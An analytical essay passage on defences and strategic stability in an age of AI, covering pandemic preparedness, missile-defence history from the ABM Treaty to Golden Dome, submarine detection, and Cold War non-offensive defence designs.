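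The timing of cyberattacks may matter as much as their number. Russia's cyberattacks played a modest part in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, partly because sophisticated operations take months to prepare. If AI cut that preparation to days, a state could disable a rival's communications just as its own army invaded, which would make a first strike more attractive.

### Stopping a pandemic

It is unclear how much AI has increased the danger of an engineered pandemic. In the only randomised trial in a real laboratory, published in February 2026, novices attempted a series of biological tasks using either an AI model and the internet or the internet alone. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate effect.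 Because it tested novices using models from mid-2025, it is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026 or what trained biologists could do with them.

DNA-synthesis screening tries to stop an attack before it starts. Laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies, which can screen orders by checking each customer and comparing the requested sequence with the genes of dangerous organisms. Most large suppliers already do this, and members of their international consortium say they have about 80 per cent of the world's capacity. But screening is largely voluntary, and a malicious buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't check, so the protection is weaker than the 80 per cent figure suggests. Screening software also has to keep up with AI that designs proteins unlike any known ones. Drexler's suggestion of monitoring gene synthesis everywhere would go much further.

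If prevention fails, early detection gives everyone else more time. Many cities already test sewage for particular viruses. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a virus that nobody was looking for. Pilot projects do this at some airports and sewage works, but it is still expensive because human viruses make up a tiny part of the genetic material in sewage. If infections double every three days, detecting the outbreak when one person in 10,000 has caught the virus, rather than one in 1,000, gains ten days.

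Ten days is short compared with the time it takes to vaccinate a population. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December. Trials, manufacturing and delivery took most of the time in between, and AI can speed up these steps much less than design. International health bodies now aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days.

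Even that target would be too slow for a fast outbreak. If infections double every three days, a single case could in principle lead to more than eight billion in 100 days, so the virus could reach most people before the first dose. If masks and clean air slow the doubling time to a week, the same 100 days produce about 20,000 cases. These measures work against unidentified viruses, so people can use them from the first day.

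Buildings can clean their air with filters or with ultraviolet light that kills microbes. Hospitals have used ultraviolet lamps near ceilings for decades. A newer type, far-UVC, uses a wavelength that barely penetrates skin, so it can shine on occupied rooms. Companies already sell both types, but few buildings have them. Trials of ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of care homes have found small effects or none, perhaps because residents also infect one another in areas without lamps.

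Stockpiling good masks is simpler. In early 2020 the United States held about 1 per cent of the masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. Reusable respirators would be easier to store, because one can last a person for months. Countries could buy them now, so the obstacle is a lack of money and political attention.

Clean air and masks must be widely used to stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and these measures prevent 80 per cent of infections wherever people use them. The outbreak shrinks only if people use them in places that account for more than 83 per cent of transmission. A government that protects only its soldiers and officials leaves the outbreak growing among everyone else. A country that stops its own outbreak remains exposed to travellers from countries that have not, so rivals have a reason to help each other.

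### What a rival could object to

Patches, formally verified software, air filters and masks pose little threat to other countries. Every country needs such defences against criminals and influenza, so buying them reveals nothing about its war plans. Rivals run much of the same software, so a fix to a widely used program protects ministries in both Beijing and Washington. Countries can also share disease data and software for screening DNA synthesis orders, but telling a rival about an unpatched flaw gives it a way to attack anyone who has not fixed it.

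Better network security could unsettle a rival that depends on spying. Rohlf (2024), in *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma*, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, and warns that other states may fear losing their easy access to foreign networks. Some of this access is reassuring, because a government that can read its rival's messages may learn that the rival is not planning an attack. If AI makes those networks secure, the government will need another way to find out, such as agreed inspections.

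The tools and research behind some defences are harder to present as harmless. An AI model that finds software flaws for a company can also find them for an intelligence agency, and a rival cannot tell from the patches how many flaws the agency has kept for itself. Similarly, to prepare a vaccine against a pathogen that does not yet circulate, scientists have to study the pathogen and sometimes what could make it more dangerous. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention allows work for protective purposes but has no inspectors to check it. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly under the cover of civilian laboratories. If a country vaccinated its troops against one rare disease without explaining why, its neighbours would have good reason to worry.

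## Missile shields: defences that threaten the other side

Air filters don't threaten other countries, but a shield against nuclear missiles can alarm a rival more than extra missiles would, because it weakens the rival's ability to retaliate much more than its ability to strike first.

### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose two states have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and either could destroy 900 of the other's in a surprise attack. The victim would still have 100, and the prospect of losing 100 cities deters the attacker. Now one state builds a shield that can stop 100 warheads. The shield makes little difference if the rival strikes first with all 1,000, because 900 get through. But if the shield's owner strikes first, the rival has only 100 warheads left to fire, and the shield stops them all. Building the shield therefore looks like preparing to strike first.

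The owner may want the shield only as protection against an accidental launch or a small nuclear state, but the rival cannot check this. The rival could double its arsenal, building ten warheads for each interceptor, so that 200 survive the same strike and 100 get past the shield. It could also hide its weapons better, so that the strike destroys 800 instead of 900. The cheapest response, planning to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, is also the most dangerous because a false alarm could start a nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

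If both states build shields of this size, each can disarm the other by attacking first, and neither can retaliate if it waits, so both have a reason to attack in a crisis.

The example exaggerates what an attacker could count on. If the strike destroyed 850 warheads instead of 900, 50 would get past the shield. If the shield stopped only 90 per cent of the 100 survivors, 10 would arrive. Few leaders would start a war if they expected to lose ten cities. But a leader who thought war was coming anyway would compare losing ten cities with losing hundreds, and the rival's planners have to allow for that.

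### The ABM Treaty

American officials accepted this reasoning before Soviet ones did. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. Kosygin objected that defences save lives and that offensive weapons were the problem. The Soviet Union was already installing interceptors around Moscow, and the United States was developing missiles that carried several warheads each, partly to overwhelm such defences.

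Soviet leaders changed their minds within five years. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which barred both countries from defending their whole territory against long-range ballistic missiles. Each country could defend its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one of the two. The interceptors protected either the leaders who could order retaliation or the missiles that would carry it out, which made a first strike less attractive while leaving most cities exposed.

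The treaty also banned interceptors based in space, at sea, on aircraft or on mobile launchers. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards. Large radars took years to build, and satellites could watch the construction, so each side would have had long warning of a breakout. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty. If AI lets states build radars and interceptors within weeks, a future treaty could not rely on slow construction for warning.

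The treaty did not end the race in offensive weapons, because a companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads. The treaty's supporters argue that shields would have made the race worse, which is plausible but impossible to test.

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, arguing that the country had to defend itself against small missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. The treaty ended in June 2002, and a day later Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2018 Putin presented a hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and described them as a response to the withdrawal.

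The United States still has only 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, based in Alaska and California, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. Russia was therefore reacting mainly to what the defence might become, though prestige may also have been a motive.

### Reagan's offer to share

The closest precedent for Drexler's proposal is the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which President Ronald Reagan announced on 23 March 1983. He asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", but admitted that defences combined with offensive weapons could look aggressive. Within days the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called the plan an attempt to disarm his country. Reagan told reporters the same week that a future president could offer the technology to the Soviet Union, and he repeated the idea for years.

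Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, set out three conditions for a stabilising shield in a February 1985 speech. The shield had to be effective. It had to survive an attack on itself, because a fragile shield would invite a first strike. Adding to it also had to cost less than adding the offensive weapons needed to beat it (a cost-exchange ratio below one), or the rival would build more missiles. The administration adopted these criteria as policy but never showed that SDI could meet them.

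At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed eliminating nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over SDI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. Gorbachev wanted research confined to laboratories for ten years, and Reagan refused. When Reagan promised to share the finished system, Gorbachev answered that he could not take the offer seriously because the United States would not sell him oil-drilling equipment or even milking machines.

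He also asked why anybody would need a shield once the missiles were gone. Reagan compared the shield to the gas masks that countries kept after agreeing not to use poison gas. Reagan's argument has some force, because 20 hidden warheads would matter far more in a disarmed world than in one with thousands.

Disbelief was only one reason why the offer failed. The table sets the main obstacles against what AI might change.

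| Obstacle in 1986 | What AI might change |
|---|---|
| No system existed yet, and a later president would have had to keep the promise | Both sides could build at the same time, so neither would have to wait for a gift |
| Sharing the design would have shown Soviet engineers how to defeat it | Inspectors might confirm agreed facts without seeing the whole design |
| Weapons in space could also attack satellites | Checks on software might help, but the hardware would keep this ability |
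| The United States was ahead and would have had its shield first | Faster production could shorten the gap, but the country with better AI would still lead |

The third obstacle, and the hardest to remove, is that an interceptor that can hit a missile in flight can usually also hit a satellite, whose path is easier to predict. In 2008 an American warship destroyed a failing American satellite with a modified SM-3 interceptor. If two rivals put shields in low orbit, each shield could attack the other, and the side that fired first might keep its own. Nitze's condition of survivability is therefore harder to meet with two space-based shields than with one.

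The Soviet position softened after Reykjavik partly because SDI came to look less threatening. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, argued publicly that the Soviet Union could overcome such a shield cheaply and should not let it hold up arms cuts. Later that month Gorbachev stopped making a deal on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI, and in December the two countries signed a treaty eliminating those missiles. He also had economic and political reasons, but the episode does not fit well with the expectation that strong shields make disarmament easier. The United States ended SDI in 1993 after spending about $30 billion.

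### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump revived the idea of a national shield in January 2025. His executive order called for defences against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which include Russia and China. He then said the system, soon renamed Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion and be ready in three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026).

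General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, now estimates that it will cost $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system broadly matching the executive order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein says the office's estimate is not for the system he is building. But the Pentagon refused the office's requests for briefings, as Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports, so outsiders cannot check his figure.

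The design the budget office costed does badly on all three of Nitze's criteria. It could engage a full attack from North Korea or a small one from Russia or China, but a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Its satellites would orbit at 300 to 500 kilometres, about the height at which Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2021 test. China destroyed a satellite much higher up in 2007. The budget office says the shield might even encourage larger attacks while deterring small ones.

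The design's clearest failure is its cost. It needs 7,800 satellites to engage ten intercontinental missiles launched at almost the same time, because interceptors must reach a missile in the three to five minutes while its engines burn, and most of the satellites are over the wrong part of the world at any given moment. The constellation costs $743 billion over 20 years, or about $74 billion for each missile it can engage at once. Counting only the first set of satellites, at $22 million each, the figure is $17 billion. A new missile might cost the attacker $200 million, an assumption generous to the defence. Even then, the defender would pay at least 86 times as much as the attacker to keep up with each new missile.

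FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) notes that the constellation's size depends on the threat it has to meet. Estimates therefore vary widely. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has given a range of $250 billion to $2.4 trillion. Wilkins's *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (2026) reports that a panel of the American Physical Society put the need at 1,600 or more interceptors for each newer, faster-burning missile, about twice the budget office's number of satellites per missile.

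Guetlein told senators that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper weapons cannot work for long, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, and he hopes lasers and AI will help cut costs. The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО* reports that he said the Pentagon will drop the space interceptors if they prove too expensive. Contractors are to begin flight tests in 2027.

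In September 2026 Guetlein described a much smaller first stage, due by 2028. It would connect existing systems to protect against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". Protecting leaders resembles the defence of a capital that the ABM Treaty allowed, and it could make leaders less hasty in a crisis. The treaty banned even a thin defence of the whole country. The second stage, due by 2035, relies on technology that does not exist yet, so a rival cannot judge from the first stage how large the shield will become.

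China has more reason to worry than Russia because its arsenal is smaller. The budget office's design includes 372 longer-range interceptors on the ground, enough to engage 93 warheads if the defence fires four at each. China has more than 600 warheads, so even an attack much smaller than its full force would get through. But if an American first strike destroyed 90 per cent of them, the shield could in principle engage all of the 60 or so that remained. This calculation assumes that every interceptor can reach every warhead and that decoys fool no interceptors. It also assumes a first strike far more successful than any planner could promise, since China hides some missiles on trucks and submarines.

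Russia and China made the same connection in a joint statement on 20 May 2026. They said Golden Dome "poses an obvious threat to strategic stability" and violates the principle that offensive and defensive arms are linked, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans* (2026). They also condemned strategies for disarming an enemy with preventive missile strikes. The worked example describes the danger of combining a shield with such strikes. Sing Tao Headline's *普京访华｜中俄联合声明点名谴责特朗普「金穹」计划 批大幅提升外空冲突风险* (2026) reports that they also said the project would turn space into a battlefield, contrary to the aims of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. That treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional interceptors.

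Russian and Chinese objections are partly self-serving. Russia still has interceptors around Moscow, and China has tested its own and was building new missile silos years before Trump signed his order. American supporters of the programme also have a real problem to solve, since even a moderate-sized attack would overwhelm the country's 44 interceptors. The budget office calls the strategic consequences "unclear" because they depend on how adversaries see the shield and respond to it.

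### Finding submarines

A state can also weaken its rival's retaliation by finding the weapons before they launch. Navies hunt submarines to protect shipping and coasts, but the same capability can threaten missile submarines, the retaliatory weapons that a first strike is least likely to destroy.

Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads, 800 of them on eight submarines at sea. A first strike can destroy the 200 on land, but a shield that stops 100 warheads would let 700 of the other 800 through. If better sensors let the attacker find and sink seven of the submarines, only 100 warheads survive, and the shield stops them. The attacker needs both the sensors and the shield to disarm the state. Britain is more exposed, because an enemy would need to find only the one missile submarine it normally has on patrol.

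In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) describe an illustrative scenario, not a forecast, in which by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have advanced as far as it would have in a century at the old pace, before the last of the twelve new American missile submarines had gone on its first patrol. One method they discuss is detecting the small disturbance that a steel hull makes in the earth's magnetic field. AI could help separate this signal from noise, or help discover superconductors that make sensitive detectors practical outside the laboratory. They acknowledge that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough in such materials.

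Magnetic detection has a limited range because the disturbance a submarine creates weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector has to be 1,000 times more sensitive to work ten times further away. Waves and rocks also create magnetic noise that a better detector can't remove. An attacker has to track nearly every submarine at once, and the defender can also use AI to design quieter submarines and better decoys. Submarines will probably stay hard to find for some time, but perhaps not for the 40 years or so that governments expect new ones to last.

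A treaty can limit interceptors because they can be counted, but progress in sensing is hard for a rival to see. New software can improve hydrophones already on the seabed, and the discoveries behind it could happen inside a data centre, where outsiders would see little. A state worried about its submarines might therefore have to assume the worst, as a state facing a growing shield does.

### Shields together with cuts

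Reagan and Drexler both argue that shields are stabilising if the two sides build them while cutting their offensive forces. For example, if each state has 100 warheads and a shield that stops 100, neither can hit the other, whoever strikes first. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler suggests that such a change might take only months.

The two states could be safe in that final position, but they have to pass through a dangerous range of shield capacity to reach it. A shield is most dangerous when it can stop the warheads that survive a first strike but not the full arsenal. The table shows how that range depends on the size of the arsenals and on how many warheads survive.

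| Warheads on each side | Share surviving a first strike | Survivors | Dangerous shield sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 100 to 999 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 800 to 999 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 10 to 99 |
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 80 to 99 |

Cutting the arsenals from 1,000 to 100 makes the range ten times narrower, and protecting the remaining warheads narrows it further. The reply therefore works only if the steps come in roughly this order:

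1. Each state makes its retaliatory weapons hard to destroy, and both limit the weapons and sensors that could destroy them.
2. They agree limits on warheads and interceptors, and inspectors show that they can count both.
3. They cut their arsenals in step, while shields stay too small to stop the survivors of a first strike.
4. They build up their shields together, passing through the dangerous range as quickly as they can.
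5. They give up most of the remaining warheads and keep the shields as insurance against hidden ones.

Nitze recommended a similar sequence in 1985, with deep cuts first and a gradual move to defences later, and warned that the transition could be tricky. AI could make that order harder to keep. Automated factories might produce interceptors within weeks, while dismantling thousands of warheads takes years unless AI speeds that up too. States could take warheads off their missiles much sooner, but they could also put them back. An agreement would therefore have to delay the shields until the cuts caught up.

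Governments are moving in the opposite order. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and Trump did not respond to a Russian offer to keep its limits for another year, according to AsiaOne's *Xi and Putin unite to criticise US, but fail to clinch big gas deal*. Some American politicians argued that the limits would hinder a response to China's nuclear build-up. When Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen in November, they promised talks on nuclear risks but did not agree to any cuts.

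Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that China wants the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 warheads each, to make substantial cuts before it accepts limits. This demand has some basis, because equal shields would weaken the smallest arsenal first. If a first strike destroyed 90 per cent of each arsenal, a shield that could stop 100 warheads would stop all 60 of China's surviving warheads, but not the 500 left to either of the others.

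Giving up nuclear retaliation would weaken some states more than others. Russia relies partly on nuclear threats to offset NATO's stronger conventional forces, as NATO once did against the Soviet army. If shields cancelled both sides' nuclear weapons, the side with the stronger army could invade with less to fear. The weaker side would therefore have little reason to accept shields unless the agreement also limited armies.

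## Non-offensive defence: force structures meant to be unable to attack

An agreement to limit armies as well as missiles needs some idea of what a harmless army looks like. From the mid-1970s a group of researchers, most of them West German or Danish, tried to design one. They called it non-offensive defence, meaning a force designed to resist invasion well but be unable to invade.

During the Cold War, NATO and Warsaw Pact armies faced each other across the border between the two German states. NATO expected a massed tank attack and planned to answer it with short-range nuclear weapons if necessary and, by the 1980s, with early strikes deep inside Eastern Europe. Science for Peace's *The Non-Offensive Defense of Europe* describes two problems with these deep strikes. An alliance planning aggression would have drawn up much the same plans, so Soviet leaders had no reason to see them as defensive.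 The strikes also had to come very early to work, so a misread warning could have started a war.

The West German researcher Horst Afheldt wanted conventional armies to meet the same standard as stable nuclear deterrence. They should not frighten the other side into striking first or offer it anything worth striking. In 1976 he proposed breaking the army into very small units spread evenly across the country.

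In 1982 an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme gave the idea a political basis in the principle of common security, which held that in the nuclear age neither side could be safe unless the other was too. Supporters of non-offensive defence saw their designs as the military half of this policy. Peace Magazine's *Lessons from Munich and Sarajevo* uses the origins of two wars to make the case. The usual lessons are that weakness tempts an aggressor, as at Munich in 1938, and that threatening war plans can turn a crisis into a war, as after Sarajevo in 1914. A strong defence that threatens nobody is meant to avoid both dangers.

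Bjørn Møller, the Danish researcher who coined the term "non-offensive defence", agreed with the long-standing criticism that almost any weapon can be used in an attack, but argued that whole forces can still be classed as offensive or defensive. An invading army needs tanks, but it also needs mobile air defence, bridging equipment and supplies that can follow it for hundreds of kilometres. It cannot get far if any of these is missing. Whether a force can invade also depends on the neighbour, since Vietnam could invade Cambodia but not China. Judging whole forces answers the critics but makes verification harder, because an observer can count tanks from a satellite more easily than judge how far an army could supply itself.

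### Webs, barriers and missing parts

An armoured column attacking Afheldt's net of small units would meet only a few of them at a time, and there would be no reserve to stop it. *The spiderweb defense* (Grin and Unterseher, 1988) described a remedy worked out by the Study Group on Alternative Security Policy, a network of soldiers, politicians and scientists that Lutz Unterseher chaired from Bonn. The Dutch physicist Egbert Boeker called it the "spider in the web", and Unterseher called the approach confidence-building defence.

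The web would consist of 450 battalions of light infantry, about 300,000 West German soldiers, with each small unit responsible for its own patch of ground. Mines and sensors would cover the strip along the border, and the infantry would be denser further inside the country. Each team would move between several protected positions and fight with mortars, automatic anti-tank launchers and drones controlled through optical fibre. Armies first used such drones in large numbers more than thirty years later, in Ukraine. The spiders would be 150 battalions of tanks, mechanised infantry and fast anti-tank units. With artillery and supply troops, they would total another 200,000 men, many from allied armies.

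An attack was supposed to fail in stages. The web would slow the invader everywhere and inflict too many losses on small groups, forcing him to concentrate his troops. The infantry and the spiders would then steer the concentrated force into a narrowing bottleneck. The spiders would strike its flanks, cut off its leading units and disappear back into the web's cover. Dummy signals and irregular obstacles would keep the enemy commander from working out what came next. Grin and Unterseher estimated that West Germany would need about 800,000 soldiers in wartime, 200,000 fewer than NATO then planned.

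The mobile units, or spiders, could not invade because they would leave their support behind in the web. The web would supply most of their information, hide their fuel and ammunition in many small depots, and jam the enemy's sensors as the spiders moved. The spiders could therefore be smaller and lighter, and would have no supply columns of their own for a long advance. A government could remove this limit by buying trucks and jammers, so its neighbours' safety would depend on how long that took and whether they noticed.

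Other designers left out different parts.

| Design | What stops an invader | What prevents an invasion of others | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area-covering net | Small infantry units everywhere | No heavy mobile units | No reserve against a concentrated thrust |
| Spider in the web | The net plus mobile units | Mobile units depend on the net | The state could give them their own supplies |
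| Fire barrier | Mines, forts and short-range missiles along the border | No ground troops able to take and hold land | Little behind the barrier if it breaks |
| Missing link | An ordinary army | It lacks one essential part, such as bridging equipment | The state could buy the part |
| Tank-free border zone | Infantry with anti-tank weapons in front, tanks far behind | Tanks have to cross the zone first, which gives warning | Moving tanks up in a crisis looks like preparing to attack |

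The weakness of the border zone led Møller to conclude that in a crisis it may be safer to keep the tanks ready near where they would fight and hold the plainly defensive troops in reserve, because calling up defensive troops alarms nobody.

### Mutual defensive superiority

Governments usually looked for stability in equal numbers. Anders Boserup, a Danish peace researcher, argued in 1988 that equality has little to do with it. Boserup and Neild (1990), in *The Foundations of Defensive Defence*, gathered the main work on the subject, including a chapter in which Boserup took up what he called mutual defensive superiority. If D is a state's strength in defence and O its strength in attack, states A and B are both safe when

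D(A) > O(B) and D(B) > O(A).

Suppose an armoured brigade counts for 3 in attack and 2 in defence, and an infantry brigade in fixed positions, which costs the same, counts for 0 in attack and 2 in defence. These weights are invented.

| Forces | O(A) | D(A) | O(B) | D(B) | Who is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each has 100 armoured brigades | 300 | 200 | 300 | 200 | Neither |
| Only A converts 60 to infantry | 120 | 200 | 300 | 200 | B |
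| Both convert 60 | 120 | 200 | 120 | 200 | Both |
| B's army is twice as large, in the same mix | 120 | 200 | 240 | 400 | B |
| B then converts 14 more | 120 | 200 | 198 | 400 | Both |

In the first case, the two sides are exactly equal, and either could win by attacking. In the second, A makes B safe without weakening its own defence, which is why some supporters urged NATO to start alone. In the last, A is safe even though B's army is twice the size of its own.

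The sums leave out geography. An attacker chooses where to strike, as in the example of the mountain passes, so A's 200 points have to be enough wherever B concentrates its 198. Boserup's chapter dealt with this problem of mobility along a long front. Cuts can make it worse, because a smaller army holds the same border more thinly. At a workshop in Washington in January 1989, Unterseher warned that both sides could become more vulnerable to surprise attack unless governments restructured their armies as they cut them. This account comes from *confidence building defense*, an annotated list from the Project on Defense Alternatives (PDA), an American research group that worked with him. The political scientist Barry Posen agreed with the warning, but judged any large move towards Unterseher's design unfeasible at the time and preferred small steps by both sides.

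### Gorbachev's cuts

The Soviet Union took up the idea before NATO did. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to shrink a military sector that consumed 15 to 25 per cent of national output, and in early 1986 he announced a policy of "reasonable sufficiency", which would give Soviet forces a defensive orientation. The Warsaw Pact then proposed that doctrine for non-nuclear forces become defensive and that the two alliances discuss it. *Beyond INF*, an article in the *World Policy Journal*, called this a remarkable departure for an alliance that had always stressed its ability to attack if its territory was violated.

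On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 soldiers without waiting for a treaty. It would withdraw 50,000 troops from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, disband six tank divisions, and remove the landing and river-crossing units. The remaining troops there would reorganise for defence. The landing and river-crossing units mattered more than their size suggests, because an army without them could hardly have crossed West Germany's rivers at speed. Removing them was close to the "missing link" design.

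It is uncertain whether the researchers influenced Gorbachev. *Beyond pleasant lunches* (Knight, 2026) traces one possible route. In January 1987 a Soviet attaché in Bonn, who also worked for the KGB, began inviting Unterseher to lunch and asking for his unpublished papers. Andrei Kokoshin, deputy director of the Moscow institute that advised the leadership on the United States, later told the historian Matthew Evangelista about his contacts with Western researchers, and Evangelista concluded that Unterseher's work had particularly influenced Kokoshin. Knight, a friend and former colleague of Unterseher, could not establish who in Moscow had asked for the papers. Gorbachev had announced his policy a year before the first lunch, so the papers are more likely to have affected which units he cut than his decision to cut.

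Western officials were slow to feel reassured. Six days before the speech, a CIA assessment predicted that Gorbachev might make bold unilateral moves and described them as a greater challenge for the West, with propaganda value. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that reassurance is hard because, when defence has the advantage, even states with aggressive plans have cause to buy defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little about a state's intentions. Only large concessions reveal much, and Gorbachev's are one of Montgomery's three test cases. This is a problem for Drexler, who expects defences to be strong and also to signal peaceful intentions. His scheme could still work without the signal, because states that satisfy Boserup's inequalities are safe whatever their rivals intend.

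### The 1990 treaty and its collapse

In November 1990 the two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which aimed to remove the ability to launch a surprise attack or a large-scale offensive. Each alliance accepted the same limits on five classes of weapon between the Atlantic and the Urals:

| Class | Limit for each alliance |
|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 |
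| Artillery | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 |

Boserup distrusted equal limits, but the choice of which classes of weapon to limit moved both sides towards his condition. States had to give up the weapons that a large offensive requires, and could keep as many mines and portable anti-tank missiles as they liked. They destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons in the first few years, exchanged data annually and let foreign inspectors visit their bases.

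Governments also tested the treaty's definitions. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the treaty area. It then assigned three army divisions to the navy as coastal defence and claimed their equipment no longer counted. The other signatories refused to accept this, and Moscow gave way in 1991. The treaty did allow genuine changes of role. A state could take certain training aircraft and helicopters out of the limited classes by removing the equipment they needed to fire weapons, and inspectors could check the result.

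The treaty set limits for two blocs, and one of them dissolved within a year. A 1999 revision replaced the bloc limits with national ones, but NATO members would not ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended the treaty. Governments also have to act on the warning time that a treaty can provide. When Russia massed troops around Ukraine in 2021, it had not supplied the treaty's data for 14 years, but Western intelligence detected the build-up and gave specific warnings. Unterseher complains in *Ukraine* that European governments overlooked these warnings or did not take them seriously.

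### Japan

Japan has kept to a declared defensive posture for longer than any other large economy. Its 1947 constitution renounces war, and later governments developed an "exclusively defence-oriented" policy. Under this policy Japan uses force only if attacked, uses no more force than it needs, and owns no weapons suited only to destroying other countries, such as intercontinental missiles and long-range bombers.

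When Japan bought American F-4 fighters around 1970, it left out their bombing computers and in-flight refuelling equipment so that neighbours would have less to fear. This was a real restraint, but it lasted only until Japan modernised the same aircraft in the 1980s and restored their ability to bomb.

In December 2022 the Japanese government decided to acquire what it calls counterstrike capability, arguing that interceptors alone could no longer cope with the missiles around Japan. It ordered up to 400 American Tomahawk cruise missiles and set out to extend the range of its own Type 12 anti-ship missile from about 200 kilometres to about 1,000. Gholz and colleagues call truck-mounted coastal weapons like the Type 12 defensive because they cannot reach far, but with the longer range the Type 12 can reach the Chinese mainland.

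Japan's government says its policy is still exclusively defensive, because it would fire the missiles only after an attack had begun on Japan or, under a 2015 law, on a close ally if that attack threatened Japan's survival. But neighbours have to plan for what the missiles can do, whatever Japan says about when it would use them. Japan's earlier restraint was not a clean test of non-offensive defence either, because Japan relied on American forces, many of them based on its territory, to do the attacking.

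### The objections

The most practical objection to a force that cannot attack is that a country may lose land and be unable to take it back. Grin and Unterseher reply that the web would stop an offensive before it got far, and that the spiders could counterattack inside their own country. They gave up only counterattacks into the enemy's country, which in a nuclear age could provoke retaliation. But the spiders depend on the web, and where an invader has settled in, the web is gone. The defender then has to attack a dug-in opponent with troops not designed for that.

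Critics also said that a defender who stays at home leaves the initiative to the enemy. Grin and Unterseher think this confuses initiative with movement. In their view, the side that decides what kind of battle takes place has the initiative, and the web would force the attacker into a battle he did not want. Their argument is persuasive for the battle itself but less so for the period before the war, since the attacker still chooses when to start it.

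A country that cannot send its army abroad can't do much for an ally. France had promised to help Poland, but its army had prepared to defend France, and in September 1939 it made only a small advance into Germany while Poland fell. Møller proposed dividing the parts of an offensive force among several countries. One would supply aircraft carriers, another transport and a third armoured units, so they could launch an offensive only together. This limits each member, but a state outside the group still faces the combined force and may find it as threatening as any other. The force might also not work at all if a member withdrew in a crisis.

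A purely defensive force can't punish an aggressor beyond destroying the forces he sends, so he can try again later. Few supporters of non-offensive defence wanted to rely on the web alone, and many accepted a small nuclear force in the background to deter nuclear attack. That leaves open what would discourage a rival from repeated conventional attacks. Ukraine's government has chosen to punish Russia by bombing its refineries.

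Strong defences can also free other troops to attack, as the German forts in the west did in the 1930s. Boserup's inequalities account for this fairly well, because the attack strength in the example already assumes that every armoured brigade leaves home while the infantry holds the border. A's better defence therefore does not add to what it can send against B. The objection would hold against a test that checked only whether a state had built defences.

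Flanagan of the Pentagon's National Defense University worried in 1988 that a peaceful Soviet leadership might give way to a hostile one. Science for Peace replied that the Soviet Union would need longer to rebuild an offensive force than NATO would need to adjust its defences. That was probably true of tank divisions.

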